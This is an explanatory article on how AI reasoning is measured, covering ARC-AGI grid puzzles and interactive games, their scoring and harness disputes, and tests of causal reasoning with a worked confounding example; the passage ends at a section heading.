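Reasoning models became the leading systems on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, when a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent at low effort and 88 per cent at high effort. The ARC Prize Foundation notes that language models without a reasoning phase still did badly on the test in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. Their poor results are fairly direct evidence against the scaling thesis in its original form.

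In 2025 the leading method was the refinement loop, which proposes a solution, checks it and uses the errors to propose a better one. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a loop by the company Poetiq. A language model writes code to solve the puzzle, and the surrounding system runs the code, checks the result, fixes errors and combines several independent runs. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. A reasoning model can do something similar within its written steps. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, while Google's more expensive Deep Think mode wrote 138,000.

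All these methods check programs against the examples, because a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. But the check can't distinguish between rules that all fit the examples, such as "take the middle cell" and "take the second-smallest number" in the made-up puzzle.

The scores in the table come from Vahdati and colleagues, Chollet and colleagues, the ARC Prize Foundation and, for o3, Beger and colleagues. The last row is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Unlike the commercial models, the competition entries ran on limited hardware.

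| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per task, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | |
| 2024 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | |
| Late 2024 | o3 (pre-release, high effort) | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | $4,500 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
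| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-1 | 96% | $7.17 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | |

Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the large fall in cost between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro to running fewer attempts in parallel.

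Yi-Chia Chen competed as Fields Model, with a system that achieved its score on tasks no entrant had seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how another leading entry worked. Several copies of an openly available language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, without internet access, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, using four data-centre chips for twelve hours. Frieder found that many design and training choices each helped, and that no single trick explained the result.

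Vahdati and colleagues surveyed the field up to February 2026 and found that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. By December, however, a system on competition hardware had scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The drop therefore didn't reflect a lasting limit, unless developers got round it by training on puzzles very similar to those in the test.

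### Training on near-copies

ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened with the commercial models, mainly because of a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning matched digits to the colours that ARC uses for them: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but that material need not have included the hidden tasks, because ARC Prize publishes hundreds of training tasks. The greater worry is that a model could overfit to the hidden tasks without any leak, by training on many similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation explains that a developer could mass-produce these by asking a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, checking the solutions automatically, training on the successful reasoning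 and repeating the process. Millions of such puzzles could cover the likely rules so thoroughly that a hidden task would nearly always resemble something in training. ARC Prize believes that this kind of overfitting is helping models, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", but does not know by how much.

Beger and colleagues tested whether models depend on the familiar format by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Since the digits are arbitrary, a solver that had found the intended rules should not have lost much. But the experiment was preliminary, and strings of punctuation may be harder for a language model to read. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

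In Chollet's formula, training on near-copies increases experience and reduces generalization difficulty, so two systems with the same ARC score could differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it. Vahdati and colleagues point out that the 2025 competition winners used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent. The score of 91.25 per cent shows a high level of skill at new puzzles of this type, but it doesn't show whether the system acquired that skill efficiently, which depends on how much it trained and on what. ARC Prize responded by replacing the static grids with interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

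### Right answers and intended rules

ConceptARC, which Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023, is a set of easier puzzles in the ARC format. It covers 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, and same and different. Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids apiece, for a total of 480 test grids. Someone who understands the concept "inside" should be able to use it in all ten tasks, so consistent success on one concept is better evidence of understanding than scattered correct answers.

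In the 2025 study that asked solvers for their rules, Beger and colleagues gave all 480 of these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, allowing one attempt per puzzle. They also used answers that Mitchell's earlier project had collected from people online. They sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and incorrect rules.

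| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models received the grids as text, worked at medium effort and could run Python code.

In one task, the top and bottom shapes disappear from each grid. One person's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's was nearly the same. In a run without Python, Gemini ranked the shapes by size, broke ties using the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. In another task, a real version of the middle-cell puzzle, Claude listed the numbers that occurred least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct. In general, people referred more often to objects,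 shapes and lines in their rules, while the models referred more often to cells, rows and numbers.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because they saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits. A person shown only the digits 8 4 3 might also think of sorting, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the common inference that models with high scores on the digit version have humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that inference, regardless of how people would respond to digits.

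The 7 per cent figure for people is also uncertain, because about 19 per cent of the rules they gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids had come from unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many people who understand a puzzle explain it carelessly, but the true gap could be considerably smaller than 20 points.

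### Newer models and new puzzles

Three members of the same group have since tested newer models in a different way. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, start from the idea that someone who has understood a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. For each ARC task, they asked models to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
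- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The five models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, they produced the correct grid 63 to 89 per cent of the time but passed all five other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of tasks. On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent.

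Part of this drop comes from requiring success on all five tests, since a solver with an 80 per cent chance on each would pass them all only a third of the time if the tests were unrelated. The researchers also used low reasoning effort for most models, and they tried each new task on only two or three of their own colleagues, who only had to produce the output grid. Nobody knows how often an ordinary person would pass all five tests, so we can't conclude from the models' 1 to 8 per cent that they are worse than people.

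Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on ordinary grids, at 63 per cent, but passed all five tests on 39 per cent of tasks. MiniMax M2.5 scored 73 per cent on ordinary grids but passed all five tests on only 21 per cent of tasks. Ranking these two models by their ordinary ARC scores would therefore mislead anyone who wanted a model that could use a rule in several ways.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) deal with contamination by generating new puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that combines scenes, ways of selecting objects and actions to perform on those objects, and used it to make 100 tasks for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each task has three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models that anyone can download, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

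The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93 per cent of tasks, but all ten on only 23 per cent. A solver that applied the right rule without mistakes would get all ten, so the model must often have had a rule that was only partly right, or have made mistakes in applying it. Unclear puzzles are not the main reason for the gap, because on 69 per cent of tasks every test grid was solved by at least one model. Qwen3.5-27B did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and badly on those that involved counting (33 per cent) or deciding whether things were the same or different (36 per cent).

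Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity just after it had read the three examples, and compared it across tasks. Tasks that called for the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar patterns even when the grids looked different. The similarity was weaker among tasks that shared one of ConceptARC's own concepts. The model apparently represents something more general than the individual puzzle, though not quite the concepts the designers chose. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers.

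They also trained a small network from scratch on the new tasks. With three examples of each task, it got 18 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each, it got 77 per cent, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three. By Chollet's definition, the extra examples did not make the network more intelligent, because it needed eight times the experience to reach the higher score.

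## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

The designers of a grid puzzle give the solver examples, but in an unfamiliar environment people have to produce their own by trying things and watching what happens. A game in ARC-AGI-3, known only as cd82, shows how much more this leaves the player to work out. The player has a container, a few keys and a small pattern in the top-left corner of the screen, and nobody explains any of them. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint.

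To win, a player needs the four abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* is designed to test. Exploration means pressing keys to find out what they do. Modelling means working out the rule behind the effects, which here is that the direction of the container decides where the paint goes. Goal-setting means guessing that the corner pattern is something to copy, and planning means putting the turns and dips in the right order. The earlier grid puzzles tested mainly modelling, but a player who understands how the paint works and mistakes the pattern for decoration will not win this game.

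### The games

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games. Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, sometimes after a short animation, and makes one move. The possible moves are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, though most games use only some of them. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

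The designers tried to exclude anything a player could know beforehand, apart from core knowledge such as the notion of an object. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that luck alone wouldn't get anyone past the tutorial levels.

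Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder and were designed to share few rules with the public ones. ARC Prize does not accept public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. To show why, it released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

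### How the score works

The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. It counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did so. A level that the agent does not complete scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the final score is the average over all games.

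Here is a made-up game with five levels, in which the agent fails the last one:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | failed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.75 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 4.75/15, or about 32 per cent. It completed four levels out of five, but because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

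An agent can therefore learn something and still get a very low score. In a six-level game, an agent scores about 0.5 per cent if it completes only the first level and takes three times the baseline number of actions to do so.

An agent that beats the baseline can score more than 100 per cent on a level, up to a cap, but published descriptions of the cap differ. Suppose the agent in the table had completed level 1 in 5 actions instead of 10. The formula in the ARC-AGI-3 paper limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which gives a level score of 132.25 per cent and a game score of 33.8 per cent. But the paper's text gives 115 per cent as the highest possible level score, which would make the game score 32.7 per cent. ARC Prize's documentation also gives 115 per cent as the maximum, and *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that infers the rules of games as programs, applies the cap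 after squaring. The formula in the paper is therefore probably a mistake.

The difference rarely matters, because a second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. In the example, that is 10/15, or 66.7 per cent. An agent can make up for slow levels by finishing others very quickly, but it cannot make up for levels it failed.

ARC Prize changed the scoring soon after the launch. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), from 14 April the baseline for each level was the median person instead of the second best, and the cap on a level's score rose from 100 to 115 per cent. One reason was that, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the lowest number of actions, however well the person played afterwards. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point, so the change explains almost none of the later progress.

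### What people score

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. It tested each game on about ten members of the public who had never seen it, and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. The 100 per cent figure is therefore a combined result for a group, as it was for the grid puzzles.

In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 people who tried bp35 did. Across all 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent by the RHAE formula.

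The forum user momom2 called the comparison of people's 100 per cent with AI's less than 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce the gap they wanted. The complaint is partly right. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is an average that penalizes every extra move. The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. But if an average person scores about 48 per cent by the same formula, the gap in March 2026 was still about 47 percentage points.

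### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

The scores below are for hidden games and come from *ARC-AGI-3* and from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), report on GPT-6 Astra, and *Results*. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | standard |
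| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | provider adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | |

ARC Prize's list of results gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95 per cent, which must come from the adapter, so the autumn scores may not be comparable with those from July. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the harnesses differed. With the standard harness, the score still rose very fast, from 7.8 to 62.7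 per cent in eight weeks.

Many smaller or cheaper models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 82 per cent on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but less than 3 per cent on these games. Evidently, a model that is good at finding the rule in examples it is given can't always find examples for itself.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games in which the two models had written down their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent on the hidden games and Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent. Coding agents compared each recording with a written strategy for the game, and people then checked the findings.

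The most common failure was noticing an effect without finding the rule behind it. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move which key turns the container, and by its sixth which key applies paint. But it never worked out that copying the pattern meant turning the container before dipping it, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. The models based their whole strategy on a superficial resemblance, though using knowledge of other games is reasonable in principle.

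Models sometimes completed a level despite misunderstanding the game, so success on one level did not show that a model had learned the rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The error did not prevent success there, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them.

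Opus 4.7 settled on a theory early and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but had trouble sticking to it. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

### Astra's notes and moves

GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on each game as it played, and ARC Prize published some of them. In a game with extendable arms of different colours, Astra wrote a three-step plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in a notation it made up for that game. The 8 and 10 are codes for two of the colours. In another game, it noted "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn number, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced.

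These notes record what a player needs to know to predict the game's next state. Opus 4.7 had seen what each key did in the painting game but had not connected the effects. Astra connected them in its notes and put them in order.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. People in the trials had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

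Astra also needed fewer actions than people. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 52 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to keep an advantage, because it thought an AI might need far more exploration even if it eventually solved the game.

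People may not have been trying to save moves, though. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. Pressing a key is faster than working out what it will do, so a sensible person would often just press it and see. Astra's low number of actions shows that it learned each game from little interaction, but people with a reason to save moves might have come closer to that number.

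Action efficiency also doesn't account for what a model learned before the game began. As with the grid puzzles, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. The hidden games are different enough to make memorized solutions useless, but the model could still learn good habits for playing this kind of game. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic hadn't explained Opus 5's large gain in July and that targeted training was a plausible factor. Nobody outside the companies knows how much such training contributed to any of these scores.

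The top models are now at or near the limit of the RHAE scale. A level score reaches its cap once an agent uses about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline, so an agent that uses half as many gets no more credit. The small difference between GPT-6.2's 100 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1 per cent is therefore very little evidence of which model learns faster.

### What a harness should let a model remember

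ARC Prize designed its official test to give every model the same minimal setup. The model receives the grid and a short instruction saying that it is playing a game and its goal is to win. ARC Prize provides no tools, but the model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to handle a new task under these conditions, without software that people have built for it.

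Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build software harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97 per cent on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0 on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that a good score with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to other games, and partly measures the intelligence of the harness's builders.

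ARC Prize also concluded from tr87 that the models had no trouble perceiving the grids. This conclusion is less certain, because the Duke harness let the model run code on its past observations. The code could have helped it read the grids as well as plan.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders object that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids.

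OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a conversation that has become too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that this was a fairer test because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT.

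The harness may have contributed to some of the failures that ARC Prize found in GPT-5.5. A model that lost its reasoning after each move might well identify the mirror effect and then start wondering about Tetris. The recordings are an accurate record of what the model did, but they aren't enough to determine how much of its confusion came from the harness.

OpenAI has the stronger case on the main point. ARC Prize's evidence was about harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, while these two settings contain no knowledge of any game. The people in the trials also kept their thoughts from one move to the next. If a model's reasoning is erased, a test of whether it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game also tests whether it can decide what to write down before it forgets. The second ability may matter for some purposes, but a model could fail because it lacks either one.

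Astra's results suggest that the second test was harder. With the provider adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even when set to use no extra reasoning, in a run that cost $23,457. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, and the run cost $26,098.

A common setup still makes models from different companies easier to compare, and it lets outsiders read everything the model carries forward. The provider adapter preserves reasoning that only the company can see. Chollet told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if they report the settings and costs clearly. OpenAI's 38.3 per cent on the easier public games is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent on the hidden ones, although the same article says that OpenAI's score beat Opus 5's. Since September, ARC Prize has promised to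 report and label results from both harnesses.

### Writing the rules as a program

Other developers have asked the model to write the rules of a game as a computer program. The agent makes some moves, writes a program that should behave like the game, and replays its recorded moves in the program. If the program produces a different grid from the one the agent saw, the rules must be wrong somewhere. Once the program matches the record, the agent can test plans in it without using moves in the real game.

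ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems of this type, with scores reported by their developers. Tycho, by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, scored 100 per cent on the public games in July at a cost of $2,986. Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, requires any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent may make further moves. *Kepler* (2026) combines mechanisms from both systems.

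A program that matches the record may still be wrong about situations the agent has not yet met. In the painting game, for example, a program could reproduce every dip made with the container facing up and be wrong about what happens when it faces left. Checking a program against the record is similar to the check that solvers use on grid puzzles and has the same weakness, but in a game the agent can make another move to decide between two rules.

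Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much the programs actually help. He built four versions of an agent around Codex, OpenAI's coding tool:

1. The first kept a description of the game in words.
2. The second also had to maintain a working program of the rules.
3. The third received extra prompts to simplify its program, for example by replacing special cases with a general rule.
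4. The fourth also had to check its program against every recorded observation.

All four could write and run code, so the experiment tested the effect of the requirement to keep a program, rather than the effect of being able to use code. Each played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

The fourth version always came first, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more resources. Simply requiring a program did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept its description only in words did better than the one that also had to maintain a program. A better model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than changing the version of the agent. When Rodionov later tried GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version that kept its description in words completed every public level, using 41 per cent fewer actions than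 the human baseline.

On the same 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent with the official harness, 38 per cent with OpenAI's two settings, and about 99 per cent with Rodionov's fourth agent. The model's weights were the same each time. The 13 per cent understated what the model could do, but the 99 per cent may overstate it, because the games had been public for months before the model came out and Rodionov had no access to the hidden ones.

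### The 2026 competition

Entrants in ARC Prize's competition work under much tighter limits. Their agents play hidden games without internet access, on one graphics processor, for at most nine hours. These limits rule out the leading commercial models.

The Duck, by Tufa Labs, won the first milestone with a score of 1.21 per cent. It is a simple loop in which an openly available model writes and runs Python code. Reki, in second place with 0.87 per cent, turns each grid into a picture, shows it to Google's Gemma 4 and keeps a memory of its reflections. ARC Prize reports that the third-placed agent, forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, worked in much the same way but could also generate several possible moves and choose between them. These extra features were all switched off in its best run.

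*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 per cent in November for a system called SARBLOH, under the same limits. According to its subtitle, success in these games depends on perception, not planning. That may be true of small models even if it is not true of the largest. By contrast, a competition system scored above 90 per cent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so learning by interaction was still much harder under competition limits.

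### Testing what a player has learned

ARC-AGI-3 rewards winning, but a player can win with a false theory, as Opus 4.7 did on a level of ka59. WorldTest, proposed in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025), tests a player's model of an environment more directly by separating learning from testing. The player first explores an environment freely, with no goal or score, and isn't told what task will follow. It then has to perform that task in a related environment.

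The separation matters because a player who knows the goal can ignore everything irrelevant to it. Someone trying to reach the exit of a maze might never notice that the walls change colour every ten moves. Under WorldTest, a later question might depend on those changes, so the player has a reason to learn how the whole environment works.

AutumnBench applies the method to 43 small grid worlds, with 129 tasks of three types. In the first, the player sees a partly hidden sequence of events and has to infer the rest. In the second, the player has to find a series of actions that leads to a given state. In the third, the player has to detect a change in the rules. A player who had learned only one successful routine would probably fail at least two of the three types.

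The researchers tested 517 people and three leading models of 2025, and the people did better than the models. Giving the models more computing power helped in some environments but not in others, which suggests that too little time to think was not always the problem. The models predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so we can't infer from this result how GPT-6 Astra or its successors would do. Astra's notes suggest that it would do much better, but those notes come from games it was trying to win. AutumnBench would test whether it also learns things about an environment that it has no immediate use for.

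## Causal understanding and tests that ask questions about it

A player can learn what a key does in an unfamiliar game by pressing it, but doctors who want to know what a medicine does may have only records of who took it and who recovered. Such records can suggest the opposite of the truth. Causal understanding includes recognizing when records mislead and still working out the right answer. Many tests of it describe a situation in words and then ask a question, so the system has to reason from the description instead of running an experiment.

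### A medicine that looks harmful

Suppose 100 people have a severe form of an illness and 100 have a mild form. Doctors give a medicine to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. The table shows how many recover.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Overall, 72 per cent of untreated patients recovered, compared with 58 per cent of treated patients. Yet among both severe and mild patients, the recovery rate was ten points higher for those who were treated. The overall figures mislead because doctors mostly treated severe patients, who were less likely to recover anyway. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (treatment) and the supposed effect (recovery).

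A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. This one has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery.

To find out what the medicine does, one has to ask what would happen if somebody set the treatment from outside, whatever the patient's severity. Judea Pearl writes this as do(treatment = yes), or in general do(X = x). The intervention deletes the arrow from severity to treatment, because severity no longer affects who gets the medicine. If severity is the only confounder, the result is the recovery rate in each group, weighted by that group's share of all patients:

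P(recovery | do(treatment = yes)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(treatment = no)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

Statisticians call this adjusting for the confounder. The raw figure of 58 per cent is an average of the same two recovery rates, 50 and 90 per cent, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe cases. The recovery rate would be 70 per cent if everyone were treated and 60 per cent if no one were.

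The numbers alone do not justify this calculation. Suppose doctors had given out the medicine at random and recorded severity a week later, and the medicine had made people severely ill. The arrow would then run from treatment to severity. The table could be exactly the same, but the raw rates would be the right ones to compare, because making people sicker would be part of the medicine's effect. Anyone deciding whether to use the medicine therefore needs to know which graph is correct.

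### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The three rungs of Pearl's ladder, also called levels, correspond to three questions about the medicine:

- Association: how likely is recovery among patients who happened to take it? (58 per cent)
- Intervention: how likely would recovery be if everyone took it? (70 per cent)
- Counterfactual: a severely ill woman took it and recovered. Would she have recovered without it?

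Answering the counterfactual question requires a structural causal model; even the correct graph and all the recovery rates are not enough. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) defines a structural causal model as a set of equations, each of which calculates one variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. The model also includes the probabilities of those background factors. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

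Let the background factor for each severe patient be a whole number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. Here are two possible equations for recovery:

| | Recovers if treated | Recovers if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | number is 50 or less | number is 40 or less |
| Model B | number is 50 or less | number is above 60 |

Both models give recovery rates of 50 per cent with treatment and 40 per cent without it. To answer the question about the woman, one first infers from her recovery that her number is 50 or less, then sets treatment to "no" and works out the result. In model A she would still have recovered if her number was 40 or less, so the chance is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. In model B she would certainly not have recovered, because the medicine helps half the severe patients and harms another 40 per cent. Even a perfect experiment that measured only recovery rates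 could not distinguish the two models, since each patient is either treated or untreated.

### Causal facts and causal reasoning

Someone can answer a causal question correctly without any of this machinery. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal knowledge that comes from experience, such as knowing that touching a hot stove burns, from reasoning by formal rules. One such rule is that a correlation between A and B, whatever they are, does not by itself establish that A causes B.

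Language models have read an enormous number of causal facts, which makes the two hard to separate. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, give the example of altitude and temperature. A researcher could measure both in many places and infer that going higher makes the air colder, but anyone can read the same conclusion on Wikipedia. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Observations alone cannot settle causal questions unless one adds causal assumptions. This is a theorem about Pearl's levels.
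2. Language models learn from text, and their design does not include equations for causal mechanisms.
3. Text contains statements of causal facts. A model can therefore learn which causal answer goes with which question in the same way it learns any other pattern in words.
4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it is therefore reciting.

The third step explains how a model could seem to be an exception to the theorem. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, and a model might correctly answer that chocolate isn't the cause because its training text included the explanation that wealth accounts for both.

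Zečević and colleagues present the claim about recitation as a conjecture, because proving it would require tracing the relevant facts through the training data. They also gave models 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45 per cent correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, but an earlier version of the work was already online, so GPT-4 may have been trained on the questions.

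Some errors seem to come from the text that models are trained on. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) describes a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models often reported causes where there were none. This may be because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but seldom mention that two events are unrelated.

One reply to the parrots argument is that text contains not only observations but also descriptions of experiments, in which somebody intervened and recorded the result. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents that only imitated an expert's experiments learned strategies that also worked on causal structures they had not encountered. If so, the theorem about observations does not rule out learning causal strategies from text.

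*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses another reply, which the researcher Jacob Andreas made in 2022. Training text is evidence about the real causes that produced it, so a network that predicts the text efficiently may come to represent those causes. This applies most directly to the beliefs and intentions of the people who wrote the text. It is less clear that the network would also represent how a medicine works.

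These replies show that a language model could learn to reason about causes, but not that any particular model has. The parrots argument also concludes too quickly that a model that learned about causes by reading is only reciting. Many textbooks explain how to adjust for a confounder, and a student who learns the method from one and applies it correctly to a new medicine is reasoning. To distinguish reasoning from reciting, a tester needs cases whose answers nobody has written down.

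### Generating questions from graphs

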